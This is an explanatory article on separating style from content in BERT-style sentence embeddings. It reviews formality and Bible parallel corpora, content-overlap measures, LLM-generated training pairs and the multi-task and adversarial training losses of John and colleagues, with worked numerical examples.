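# Separating style from content in the sentence embeddings of pre-trained language models

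## What a sentence embedding holds and why one would divide it

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a whole sentence. Programs that search, cluster or classify text often work on these vectors instead of the words, because vectors of the same length are easy to compare. The vectors usually come from a pre-trained language model, which is a neural network that has learned general regularities of a language from large amounts of unlabelled text before any training for a particular task. Well-known examples are BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, and its close relative RoBERTa.

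An embedding mixes together the information a model encodes about a sentence, including its topic, tone, grammar, and perhaps traces of who wrote it. Research on disentangled representations tries to separate this information. A representation is disentangled when each of its parts carries only one kind of information. Here the two kinds are style (how something is said) and content (what is said, which two paraphrases share).

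A reader can easily see that "Gotta see both sides of the story" and "You have to consider both sides of the story" share their content but differ in style. The sentences come from Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus (GYAFC), a collection of about 110,000 pairs of informal and formal sentences that Rao and Tetreault (2018) presented in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*. Somebody posted the informal sentence on Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer forum, and a paid worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk rewrote it formally. Whether one can also detect the shared content and different style in BERT's vectors for the two sentences is harder to determine, and it depends on how BERT makes those vectors.

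### From words to one vector

BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token, CLS, in front of every input. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) build each token's starting vector by adding a vector for the token itself, one for its position, and one for the sentence it belongs to when the input holds two. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of the model and 24 in the larger. In each layer, self-attention updates every token's vector with information from all the other tokens, both before and after it. By the top of the stack, the vector for "sides" also carries traces of "Gotta" in one sentence and of "consider" in the other.

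The model outputs one vector per token, each with 768 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger. The informal sentence has seven words and the formal one nine, so their outputs differ in length and are hard to compare directly. Researchers therefore pool the token vectors into a single vector of fixed size, either by keeping only the CLS vector or by averaging the token vectors number by number. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) describes both methods as the convention and uses the average, taken over the last few layers.

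Devlin and colleagues use the CLS vector as the summary of the input when they fine-tune BERT (train it further on a labelled task), but they note that without fine-tuning it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence. Pre-training shaped it for deciding whether one passage follows another in a document. *Universal Text Representation from BERT* (2019) compares four ways of pooling and reports that averaging did best in every category of task. It also reports that CLS vectors from the upper layers generally did better than those from the lower layers.

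### Information without a readable layout

BERT's main pre-training task explains much of why style and content end up in the same vector. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in a corpus of books and Wikipedia articles, about 3.3 billion words long, and trained the network to predict them. In "You have to ___ both sides of the story", the words "see", "hear" and "consider" all suit the meaning. A network that also encodes how formal the surrounding words are has slightly better odds of picking the right one, so training encourages it to keep style alongside content. But the task doesn't reward it for keeping formality in some of the vector's 768 numbers and meaning in the others. Later computations take weighted sums over the whole vector, and these can use a piece of information equally well whether it is in one number or spread across three hundred.

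A single dimension of a sentence embedding is unlikely to encode a property such as formality. Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, describe the outputs of models like BERT as monolithic vectors that combine a range of features. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that individual neurons in the network's final layer can appear to encode a single, simple concept when they in fact encode something far more complex, and that the effect recurs across the model. The paper's results are a reason to distinguish directions in the vector space that track a concept within one dataset from directions that track it everywhere. Huang and Wu (2024), in *Ravel*, study a much larger model, Llama2-7B, and also argue for looking beyond single neurons to features distributed across many activations.

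The information may still be in the vectors. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tested ordinary BERT vectors in two ways and got very different results. In one set of tests, they ranked sentence pairs by the cosine similarity of their vectors and compared the ranking with human ratings of similarity in meaning. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and treats all dimensions equally. In the other set, they trained a simple classifier on the vectors for tasks such as recognising sentiment or the type of a question. For comparison, they also tested GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context.

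| Sentence vector | Cosine similarity against human ratings (rank correlation × 100, seven datasets) | Trained classifier (accuracy in %, seven tasks) | The paraphrase task among those seven (accuracy in %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 61.32 | 81.52 | 72.87 |
| Average of BERT token vectors | 54.81 | 84.94 | 69.45 |
| BERT's CLS vector | 29.19 | 84.66 | 71.13 |
| Sentence-BERT, smaller model | 74.89 | 87.41 | 76.00 |

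When sentences are compared by cosine similarity, BERT's vectors score lower than GloVe's, and the CLS vector scores much lower. With a trained classifier, BERT's vectors score higher on average. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the reversal to the classifier's ability to give more weight to the dimensions that matter for its task, which cosine similarity cannot do. This explanation fits the averages well, but on the one paraphrase task, in the last column of the table, the raw BERT vectors score below GloVe's even with a classifier. The weighting of dimensions may therefore not be the only reason the raw vectors capture meaning poorly.

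The bottom row shows Sentence-BERT, which is BERT after under 20 minutes of further training on sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. This training raised the correlation from 54.81 to 74.89. It also made the choice of pooling much less important. On a development set, the averaged version scored 80.78 and the CLS version 79.80. A modest amount of fine-tuning can thus change the geometry of the vectors a great deal, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to rearrange an embedding. Sentence-BERT uses fine-tuning to bring sentences of similar meaning together, but it does not divide the vector into parts.

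### What a correct split would do with the pair

Comparing two texts by a single vector each gives one similarity score, though texts can resemble each other in topic, genre, authorship or sentiment. Vishnubhotla, Hirst and Rudzicz (2021), in *An Evaluation of Disentangled Representation Learning for Texts*, call this a fuzzy measure of similarity and see two benefits in dividing the vector into content and style. Users could search for texts that share either content or style, and a rewriting system could combine the content vector of one sentence with the style vector of another.

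Comparing the GYAFC pair with another pair from the corpus illustrates the first of these gains. The second pair is "I'd say it is punk though" and its formal rewrite, "However, I do believe it to be punk". Suppose the embedding has a style part and a content part. Of the other three sentences, the nearest to "Gotta see both sides of the story" should be "You have to consider both sides of the story" when we compare the content parts, and "I'd say it is punk though" when we compare the style parts. The remark about punk has little in common with "Gotta see both sides of the story" apart from the casual tone.

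Each part has to hold its own kind of information as well as lack the other kind. If the only requirement were that paired sentences match in the content part, a network could meet it by giving every sentence the same content vector. That vector would hold no style, but it would hold no content either, and "Gotta see both sides of the story" would match the remark about punk as closely as it matched the other sentence in its pair.

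"Consider" is more formal than "see", but it also suggests a little more deliberation, and "You have to" supplies a subject that "Gotta" leaves out. Treating the two sentences as paraphrases means counting those differences as style. Such rephrasing is common in the corpus. Rao and Tetreault examined a sample of rewrites by hand and found it in 47% of them, about as often as changes of capitalisation (46%) and more often than changes of punctuation (40%). A network could probably separate a missing capital letter from the meaning of a sentence easily, but rephrasing is harder to separate because the same words convey both tone and meaning.

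An encoder is the network that turns a sentence into a vector, or into two vectors if its output has been divided. A classifier predicts a label, such as "formal" or "informal", from a vector. A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains after the encoder is finished and frozen, to test what the vector still reveals. An adversary is a classifier trained alongside the encoder to predict, say, formality from the content part of the output, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

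Leakage is the information that a probe can still recover from the part that should not hold it. If formal and informal sentences are equally common, random guessing will label about half of them correctly. If a probe reaches 80% accuracy using only the content part, that part still holds information about style. Content can also leak into style. *StyleDistance* (2024), a study of embeddings that should represent style alone, describes this "content leakage" and the harm it does in tasks such as identifying authors. Such leakage might lead a program that compares writing styles to attribute two forum posts to one person because both discuss divorce.

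### Dave's thesis and the question behind it

*Disentangling Representations in Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021) is Aniruddha Dave's master's thesis in computer science at the University of Virginia, advised by Yangfeng Ji. Dave notes that pre-trained models do well on many tasks, but their representations hold so much overlapping information that it is hard to tell which of it produces the good results. He also asks whether the results could improve further if the information had an interpretable form. As a test case, the thesis examines whether style and content can be disentangled in a pre-trained model's sentence representations.

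The method divides the latent space, the space of the model's internal vectors, into parts and fine-tunes them with multi-task and adversarial objectives so that they encode different information. Dave demonstrates the approach on parallel datasets from various domains, in which the same content appears in different styles. Dave concludes that style and content spaces can be disentangled from the sentence representations, and describes the approach as simple yet effective.

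Dave also calls the approach novel, which is fair in a narrow sense. According to Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Romanov and colleagues had already combined adversarial losses with losses that encourage the wanted information. They did so in 2019 in an encoder-decoder, a network that encodes a text and then generates text from the encoding. The thesis adds a different starting point. It reorganises a vector that a pre-trained model already produces, so its result is relevant to models that people use for other purposes.

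In an evaluation published the same year, Vishnubhotla and colleagues are less optimistic and conclude that current models still need considerable supervision to perform well. The two conclusions can be reconciled because a parallel dataset is a strong form of supervision. Someone has already paired the sentences that share content and marked how their styles differ. Dave concludes that the split can succeed with that kind of help, which leaves open how well it would work on ordinary text, where "Gotta see both sides of the story" has no formal counterpart.

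A good split would help interpretability by letting a researcher test each part of the embedding separately. A program that groups forum posts by topic should need only the content part, and one that flags casual wording in a business letter should need only the style part. If each program did as well with its part as with the whole vector, that would begin to answer Dave's question about which information matters for which task. However, the fine-tuning that separates style from content also changes the embedding. Dave's question is about the information that made BERT's original embeddings useful, however tangled it was, but the researcher can examine only the parts of the reorganised version.

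## Deciding what counts as style and choosing the data

Before dividing BERT's vector for a sentence, a researcher has to decide which properties of the sentence count as style. The choice seems easy for the informality of "Gotta see both sides of the story", but it is harder for a restaurant review that calls the soup gross, because the disgust could be part of what the reviewer is saying or how they say it. Some researchers treat such sentiment as style and others treat it as content, and this choice affects which datasets they can use and what they later count as leakage.

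### Whether sentiment is a style

Most methods for separating style from content grew out of style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in a different style. According to Vishnubhotla and colleagues, many researchers in that field define style as any factor of variation that a system can manipulate, which includes sentiment and even topic. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019) is typical. It treats changing the formality of GYAFC sentences and switching Yelp restaurant reviews between positive and negative as instances of the same problem. A review with more than three stars counts as positive and one with fewer than three as negative. Star ratings give researchers free labels, which probably explains some of this definition's popularity. But a system that succeeds at the Yelp task turns praise for a restaurant into a complaint, which changes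 the meaning of the review.

Other researchers hold that a change of style must preserve meaning. Carlson, Riddell and Rockmore (2017), in *Evaluating prose style transfer with the Bible*, make this part of the task definition. Vishnubhotla and colleagues agree, pointing out that linguists and people who study authors' writing habits statistically use the word "style" this way. They also argue that requiring a restyled sentence to be a paraphrase gives a measurable standard for what a model may change, which seems the stronger reason.

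But few styles other than formality comfortably meet this standard. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) surveys the styles that researchers have tried to transfer. It separates unintended styles, such as traces of a writer's age or personality, from intended ones, such as formality or sarcasm. It marks some styles with an asterisk as "on the fence between content and style", because changing them loses a substantial amount of content, but includes them since researchers have used them for style transfer.

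Its examples show how much content can get lost. One pair is meant to differ in personality, from money-minded to optimistic, but "I would totally pay $100 for this plate" becomes "It will taste positively wonderful", which drops the offer to pay. In another pair, meant to change a reviewer's apparent gender from male to female, a restaurant that was "making very solid food" is now "making me very happy". By the paraphrase definition, both pairs differ in content.

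A third option is to define style according to the application. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, study which features of a text affect an outcome, such as how the wording of a course description affects enrolment. They define content as whatever the user cannot change and style as whatever the user can. An instructor who teaches Bayesian statistics can't change the subject of her course, so the subject is content, but she can make the description less stiff. They note that the literature usually treats sentiment as style, but that it can also reasonably be called content, because reversing it can change what a reader learns from the text. In their experiments, they count it as style in one set of reviews and as content in another.

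Experiments can use different definitions of style as long as each one states its choice. If a probe can predict sentiment from the content part of an embedding, that is leakage when sentiment counts as style, but expected when it counts as content. Leakage figures therefore can't be compared across studies without checking how each study defined style. Defining style as what varies between paraphrases has an advantage for work on embeddings, because two people can check whether two sentences mean the same thing without first agreeing on a theory of style.

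### Why unlabelled text is not enough

In general, an algorithm cannot find style and content in ordinary text without labels or paired examples. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this, assuming that a few hidden, independent factors generate the data. Whenever there are at least two such factors, there are infinitely many ways to remix them into new factors that have exactly the same distribution, with every new factor depending on all of the old ones.

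A small case makes this concrete. Suppose that a number *s* sets a sentence's style and a number *c* sets its content, and that each independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

*u* = (*s* + *c*) / √2 and *v* = (*s* − *c*) / √2.

These two numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Anyone who has *u* and *v* can recover *s* and *c*, so a model that starts from *u* and *v* can generate the same sentences, equally often, as one that starts from *s* and *c*. An algorithm given only the sentences therefore cannot determine which pair was used, even though *u* and *v* are each half style and half content.

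Rotating the factors like this works for bell curves, but the theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones. The proof applies only to independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to dependent ones. They also say the result doesn't rule out success in practice. Real data may have structure that an algorithm can exploit if its designers build in suitable assumptions, called inductive biases.

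To test how well the existing assumptions worked, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods, six settings of each method and 50 random seeds. The seed and the setting seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some of the models were well disentangled, but they found no reliable way to tell which without the true labels. They also found no evidence that disentangled representations let later classifiers learn from fewer examples. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe one of the six methods, the β-VAE, as very successful on images and say that text is still far from such a clean separation, but these results cast some doubt on the success on images too.

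The experiments used images of simple objects, so they are indirect evidence about sentences. The theorem's reasoning applies to sentences more easily, because BERT's pre-training also doesn't favour any particular layout of style and content.

A pair of paraphrases resolves the ambiguity. If two sentences have the same *c* but different values of *s*, then *u* and *v* both differ between them. If an algorithm has the information that the two sentences share their content, it can reject *u* and *v* as candidates for the content part. A style label helps less, because it identifies what the style part should predict but doesn't directly show which sentences mean the same thing.

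### Three parallel corpora

Texts labelled by style are much easier to find than pairs of texts with the same content in different styles. Troiano and colleagues observe that writers hardly ever produce such pairs and that paying people to write them is expensive, while collections in a single style, such as children's books or scholarly papers, are more accessible. But these collections may share little content. A network could tell a children's book from a biochemistry paper by the word "enzyme" without encoding anything about how either author builds a sentence.

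That shortcut is not available in a parallel corpus, because each passage occurs in every style. Vishnubhotla and colleagues evaluate on three such corpora. They also trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on each corpus to check how easily the styles can be told apart. The last column of the table gives its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

| Corpus | Size | Styles | Source of the parallel texts | What marks shared content | F1 for predicting style from the text |
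|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GYAFC | About 110,000 pairs | 2: informal and formal | Paid workers rewrote forum sentences | The pairing | 0.87 |
| Bible translations | 8 versions of 31,096 verses, close to 870,000 pairs | 8: one per version | Translators working in different periods | The verse number | 0.72 |
| PersonageNLG | 88,000 utterances, each with its facts | 5: one per personality type | A computer program | A list of the facts expressed | 0.99 |

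GYAFC is the closest of the three to everyday writing. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) still calls it a standard benchmark. Its training sets hold 104,562 pairs, and the development and test sets bring the total to 119,679. Vishnubhotla and colleagues put its size at 120,000 pairs, probably because they count all of these sets.

Rao and Tetreault's formality corpus covers a narrower range than its labels suggest. Its sentences come from only two sections of Yahoo Answers, Entertainment & Music and Family & Relationships, chosen because they held the most informal writing. Rao and Tetreault left out questions and sentences shorter than 5 words or longer than 25. On a scale from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), an automatic scorer gave the informal sentences in the music section an average of −1.06 and their formal rewrites 0.12.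 Its scores correlate only moderately with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.56), but they suggest that the "formal" half of the corpus is roughly neutral. A style part trained on these pairs will learn to separate casual writing from tidy writing, but will see little that could teach it the style of very formal texts such as legal notices.

Another weakness of the training pairs is that only the formal sentences come from paid workers, so a classifier can learn to use any habit those workers shared as a marker of formality, whether or not the habit is formal.

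The Bible offers more styles for the same content. Carlson and colleagues released eight public-domain versions, aligned verse by verse. Any two versions give 31,096 verse pairs, so the 28 possible combinations give about 870,000. Translators have strong reasons to preserve the meaning of the text, so these pairs are probably closer to true paraphrases than crowd workers' rewrites are. However, "style" here means the wording of a particular translation, and every sentence comes from the same book. A network that can recognise Webster's version may not have learned anything that applies to a business letter.

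*Controlling Personality-Based Stylistic Variation with Neural Natural Language Generators* (2018) introduced PersonageNLG, an artificial dataset built to test whether neural networks can separate style from content. A program receives a list of facts, for instance that a restaurant serves Indian food and has an average customer rating, and expresses them in the style of five personality types. The disagreeable version begins "Actually, basically, everybody knows that nameVariable is an Indian restaurant", where "nameVariable" stands in for the restaurant's name. The agreeable version begins "Let's see what we can find on nameVariable".

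The list of facts is a great advantage because it lets researchers test whether the content part holds a specific fact, such as the type of food, whereas GYAFC only shows that two sentences match. However, the program makes style nearly trivial to detect, as the F1 of 0.99 suggests, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues concede that text with two such separable aspects is rare in the real world. The five labels are also coarse, because the program varies 36 stylistic settings and each personality combines several of them. The phrase "everybody knows that" is arguably a claim about the restaurant's fame, and counts as style only because the list of facts leaves it out.

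Paired data is useful for evaluation even when a method doesn't train on the pairs. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* uses GYAFC's alignments only to evaluate its results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues complain that few papers on disentangled text representations use paired data even for evaluation. Most test only on the unpaired data they trained on, which makes it hard to tell whether content was preserved.

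### Measuring how much content the styles share

Texts in different styles share all their content in a fully parallel corpus, and almost none in a comparison of children's books with scholarly papers. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) study the cases in between in *Style or Content?*. They are concerned that the usual safeguard, testing a classifier on held-out examples, can't reveal whether it relies on content instead of style. If the formal texts in the training data tend to be about enzymes, those in the test data probably are too, so a classifier that has learned only to recognize texts about enzymes will still score well.

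They define content overlap as

α = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S),

where S is the style label and C is the identity of the passage. H(S), the entropy of the label, is the average number of bits it takes to specify the style. For two equally common styles this is 1 bit, and for *k* equally common styles it is log₂ *k*. I(C;S), the mutual information, is the number of those bits that someone already has on learning which passage it is, before reading the wording. When each passage occurs in only one style, the passage gives the label away completely and α is 0. When each passage occurs in every style, it gives nothing away and α is 1. Dividing by H(S) keeps the scale the same however many styles there are.

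Liu and colleagues build a dataset with a chosen α from a pool of passages that each exist in all *k* styles. They give each style a number of passages equal to the pool's size divided by *k*. A fraction α of these passages is the same for every style, and the rest are each used in only one style.

With two styles, a pool of 10,000 passages and α = 0.4, each style gets 5,000 passages, of which 2,000 are shared and 3,000 are exclusive. The dataset has 10,000 texts, 4,000 from shared passages and 6,000 from exclusive ones, and uses only 8,000 of the passages in the pool. Knowing the passage leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about style for the shared texts and none for the exclusive ones, an average of 0.4 bits. The passage therefore provides 0.6 bits of information about style, and 1 − 0.6/1 recovers α = 0.4. Someone who had memorised which passages go with which style and ignored the wording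 would label 80% of these texts correctly.

The experiments use seven English Bible translations, five for training classifiers and two that the classifiers never see. Liu and colleagues dropped translations with missing verses, those whose archaic or simplified language gave them away at once, and near copies of other translations. They cut the rest into chunks of five verses. Then they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to name the translation that a chunk came from. They trained separate classifiers at six levels of overlap, with three random seeds each, and tested every classifier at all six levels. These are the results for two translations, the American Standard Version and Darby's, where guessing would score 50%:

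| Overlap in training | Accuracy at the same overlap (%) | Accuracy when styles share no content, α = 0 (%) | Accuracy when styles share all content, α = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 55.3 |
| 0.2 | 94.7 | 88.5 | 65.4 |
| 0.4 | 91.5 | 84.2 | 75.5 |
| 0.6 | 89.5 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| 0.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| 1.0 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 86.7 |

The classifier with the highest accuracy on matched data is the worst at detecting style. Trained with no content overlap between styles, it reaches 94.9%, but falls to 55.3%, only slightly above chance, when content no longer helps. The classifier trained at full overlap scores between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level of overlap in the test data. Training at 0.8 overlap gives the same 86.7% on fully shared content as training at 1.0, so the corpus doesn't have to be perfectly aligned.

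Because some test sets are easier than others, Liu and colleagues also compare results when the training and test overlap levels are swapped. Training at 1 and testing at 0 gives 87.4%, while the reverse gives 55.3%, an advantage of 32.1 points for training at the higher overlap. Averaged over all pairs of levels, the advantage is 15.4 points for two translations and between 8.5 and 12.7 for three to five. These gaps are large enough to be convincing without the reported p-values, which are below 0.001 but come from tests that each treat 45 differences from only 18 trained classifiers as independent.

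The collapse is less complete with more translations. Classifiers trained at zero overlap on five translations score 52.1% on fully shared content, where guessing would give 20%. So they learn something about style, but much less than you might infer from their 96.0% on matched data.

These numbers are puzzling because no chunk appears in both the training and the test data, so a classifier can't be recognising passages it has memorised. The explanation may be that the exclusive chunks were assigned sequentially. If that followed the order of the text, one translation supplied mostly earlier books of the Bible and the other mostly later ones, in both training and test data. A classifier could then do very well by recognising differences in content between the earlier and later books.

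If so, the shortcut is topic, which α doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat two chunks as either identical or different, however closely related they are. This makes the formula less useful outside a parallel corpus. On an ordinary forum, hardly any two posts are identical, so α is close to 0 whether or not the formal and informal posts discuss the same subjects. To use α there, a researcher would have to match passages by something coarser than identity, such as topic.

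### What happens to content inside the classifier

Accuracy doesn't show what a classifier still encodes, so Liu and colleagues froze each one and took the 256 numbers in the layer just before its decision. They trained two linear maps, one per translation, to bring the vectors for the same chunk close together, then tested whether a chunk's nearest neighbour in the other translation was the same chunk. It was more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained at zero overlap, but less than 10% of the time for those trained at full overlap. The trend was the same for translations that the classifiers had never seen.

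All the classifiers began with similarly high retrieval because pre-trained RoBERTa encodes a lot of content. Retrieval then fell gradually. By the twentieth pass through the training data, it was below 0.2 at full overlap but still above 0.8 at zero overlap. Looking only at how the vectors spread out would miss this difference, because a single direction accounts for more than 94% of their variance at every level of overlap.

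The classifier was trained without an adversary or any other penalty for keeping content, yet content faded once it stopped being useful for predicting the label. Someone building a style part can therefore use well-overlapped data to remove some of the content before adding any adversarial loss.

The result still doesn't show that the content was removed. The probe's maps are linear, so it could miss information stored nonlinearly. Even if the probe can't find the exact chunk, the embedding may indicate roughly which book the chunk came from. The result also rests on one model and one text, though a long one.

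### Pairs written by a language model

Few texts exist in as many English versions as the Bible. Wibisono and Wang tried having a large language model write the missing half of each pair instead. They prove that a method trained on same-content pairs and same-style pairs separates content from style perfectly if all its training losses reach zero. The proof assumes that content and style are statistically independent (α = 1 in Liu and colleagues' terms) and that each pair actually shares the content or style it is meant to share.

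The method works in a toy setting. The sentences follow a template, such as "This pumpkin is fabulous and glorious", where the food or drink is the content and the sentiment of the adjectives is the style. A probe on the style part identifies the sentiment every time but distinguishes food from drink with 52% accuracy, about chance. Probes on two existing style embeddings, one of them StyleDistance, distinguish food from drink with 97% and 96% accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair because the new method was trained on these templates, but the existing embeddings still contain a lot of information about content.

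Results were much worse with real headlines. Wibisono and Wang collected 20,000 from general-news websites and had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small language model, write two variants of each. The first was meant to keep the content but completely change the style, and the second to keep the style but change the subject to universities. For the second, they had to specify in the prompt that keeping the style meant using the same grammatical structure with different nouns, verbs and adjectives. For example, the model changed "Queen Camilla is a mom of 2: What to know about her children" to "Professor Thompson is a mentor of 10: What to know about her students".

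The trained system reconstructed the original embeddings well, but it did not separate style from content well. The style part mostly held grammatical structure. When Wibisono and Wang combined the content of "West Australians boast about their abundance of lettuce" with the style of a "How to" headline about investing in sustainable food, the result was "How to farm in Australian wildlife: Sexy New Zealand", which has the "How to" and the colon but doesn't mention lettuce.

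Wibisono and Wang blame the narrow supervision, which surely mattered. They had hoped the style part would cover choices like formality and directness, which two headlines can share without sharing any grammar, but the system learned the definition of style that was in the prompt.

The same-content pairs may also have been faulty. In one of the published examples, "Whoopi Goldberg tells racist fantasy fans to 'get a job'" becomes "Whoopi Goldberg Urges Fans of Racist Fantasy to Seek Employment Opportunities". The paraphrase applies "racist" to the fantasy instead of the fans, so training on that pair teaches the content part to ignore a difference in meaning. One example doesn't show how common such errors were, but checking a few hundred pairs by hand would have taken little effort compared with training on all of them.

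A second study, on restaurant reviews, went better. The same language model wrote one-sentence reviews of Asian restaurants, each naming a restaurant and a dish and commenting on the taste. It then paraphrased each review to create the same-content partner. To create the same-style partner, it kept the grammatical structure but changed the restaurant, dish and sentiment, so sentiment now counted as content. Wibisono and Wang rewrote ten reviews in the styles of 100 others and scored the sentiment of the results from −2 to 2. Nine of the ten reviews had average scores with the correct sign, though all ten averages were smaller than 1 in magnitude. The exception was a complaint about over-salted chicken, which averaged +0.53.

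Some rewrites were odd. One turned a review that called a restaurant's Pad Thai awful into "Panda's Palace serves an exquisite Pad Thai terribly". Wibisono and Wang judge that the separation works reasonably well on average but isn't exact, which is fair for sentiment. But the prompt defined style as narrowly as it had for the headlines, so the improvement may be due more to the material, since short reviews with the same few elements leave less room for error. The original reviews also varied in formality, but the published checks consist of reading the rewrites and scoring their sentiment, so they don't establish whether the style part captured anything about formality.

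## Training the split with multi-task and adversarial losses

Once researchers have labelled or paired sentences, they need a training objective that puts style in one part of the vector and content in the other. John, Mou and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, combine two losses for style, two for content and one for reconstructing the sentence. John (2018) developed an earlier version in a University of Waterloo thesis, *Disentangled Representation Learning for Stylistic Variation in Neural Language Models*.

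John and colleagues trained their own small network on unpaired Yelp and Amazon reviews rather than starting from BERT. They treated sentiment as the style, though it doesn't count as style under the paraphrase definition. Someone separating formality in BERT's vectors would change both the network and the style attribute, but could keep most of the losses.

### The two style losses

The encoder is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running state of 256 numbers. A linear map turns the final state into the sentence vector

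*h* = [*s*; *c*],

where the brackets mean that the style part *s*, with 8 numbers, and the content part *c*, with 128, stand end to end. Before training, this division is only a convention. The first 8 numbers have no special connection with style until the losses create one.

A small classifier then predicts the sentiment label from *s*. It computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the 8 numbers in *s* and converts the scores to probabilities. The multi-task loss for style is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the right label. Training adjusts both the classifier and the encoder to lower this loss, so the encoder learns to put sentiment in *s*.

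An encoder could satisfy this loss perfectly by putting sentiment in both parts. To keep sentiment out of *c*, John and colleagues add an adversary, a second classifier of the same form that learns to predict sentiment from *c*. They treat *c* as a fixed input while training the adversary, so the gradient, which shows how to change each number in a network to reduce a loss, does not reach the encoder. If it did, the encoder would learn to make sentiment easier to predict from *c*.

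The encoder's own update comes afterwards, with the adversary held fixed. The adversarial loss rewards the encoder for raising the entropy of the adversary's prediction,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the possible labels. Entropy is lowest when the adversary is certain and highest when it gives every label the same probability.

The Yelp review "the food is excellent and the service is exceptional" can illustrate one update, with invented probabilities. Suppose the classifier on *s* gives "positive" a probability of 0.8, so the multi-task loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. The adversary, just updated, predicts "positive" with probability 0.9 and "negative" with 0.1 from the content part. The entropy of this prediction is 0.325 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). John and colleagues weight the multi-task loss by 10 and the entropy by 1, so these two terms contribute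 10 × 0.223 − 0.325 = 1.91 to the total loss that the encoder is trained to minimize.

Now suppose the encoder changes *c* so that the same adversary outputs probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The entropy rises to 0.673, near its maximum of ln 2 = 0.693, and the contribution falls to 1.56. Raising the classifier's probability from 0.80 to 0.83 would have achieved about the same reduction. With these weights, a slight improvement in the style part therefore lowers the loss about as much as a large drop in how much style the content part reveals.

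An average entropy of 0.673 may also be a better result than it looks. About 60% of the Yelp sentences share one label, so an adversary that learned nothing from *c* except how common each label is would always predict probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which have an entropy of 0.673. If the average stays above that value on such data, the adversary hasn't learned the base rate and is probably training too slowly to match the encoder.

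### A bag of words in place of content

Reviews have star ratings but no label for their content, so John and colleagues approximate content with a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs in a sentence and ignores the order. They leave out stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "is") and words from a published list of sentiment terms. For the review above, only "food" and "service" remain, each with a target probability of 0.5.

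The content losses follow the same pattern as the style losses. A classifier on *c* predicts the bag of words, and an adversary is trained to predict it from *s*. If the classifier gave "food" 0.2 and "service" 0.1 (again, invented numbers), its loss would be −0.5 ln 0.2 − 0.5 ln 0.1 = 1.96. The lowest possible loss for this review is 0.693, since two words must share the probability. The encoder is trained to lower this loss while raising the entropy of the adversary's predictions from *s*. John and colleagues chose entropy partly because it extends easily from two sentiment labels to thousands of words.

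A bag of words is a crude description of a sentence's content. It is identical for "The chef called the waiter" and "The waiter called the chef", and it treats "meal" and "food" as different content. However, it requires no annotation beyond the word lists.

The lists affect the results. In the preprint of the paper, John and colleagues compare four vocabularies by having the trained model rewrite Yelp reviews with the opposite sentiment. With every word included, 82.2% of the rewrites had the intended sentiment according to a separate classifier. Leaving out the sentiment words raised this to 87.2%, and leaving out the stopwords as well raised it to 93.4%. Leaving out the sentiment words helps because, if "excellent" is in the target for *c*, one loss trains the encoder to store the word there while another trains it to hide the sentiment the word reveals.

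### The full objective and the order of updates

A decoder, which is a second recurrent network, generates the sentence again from *h*. The reconstruction loss adds up −ln *p* for each correct word. It requires *s* and *c* together to hold enough information to rebuild the sentence, but doesn't care which part holds what. The complete objective for the encoder is

*J* = reconstruction loss + 10 × (style loss on *s*) − 1 × (entropy of the style adversary on *c*) + 3 × (content loss on *c*) − 0.03 × (entropy of the content adversary on *s*).

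The entropies have minus signs because training minimises *J* and the encoder should make the entropies large. John and colleagues chose the four weights by searching within two orders of magnitude of 1 and keeping the values with the best validation results.

The content adversary's entropy has a much smaller weight (0.03) than the other terms, but it can grow much larger because the adversary chooses among far more options. With the Yelp vocabulary of about 9,200 words, it can reach about ln 9,200 = 9.1 nats, against 0.693 for the style adversary. After weighting, the largest possible contributions are about 0.27 and 0.69, which are much closer than the weights themselves.

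For each small batch of sentences, training does three things in order:

1. It updates the style adversary to predict sentiment better from *c*.
2. It updates the content adversary to predict the bag of words better from *s*.
3. It holds both adversaries fixed and updates the encoder, the decoder and the two multi-task classifiers to lower *J*.

The cycle repeats for 20 passes through the data. After step 3, the old adversary may fail only because the information has moved to other numbers in *c*, so the next round retrains it to detect the information in the current encoder's output.

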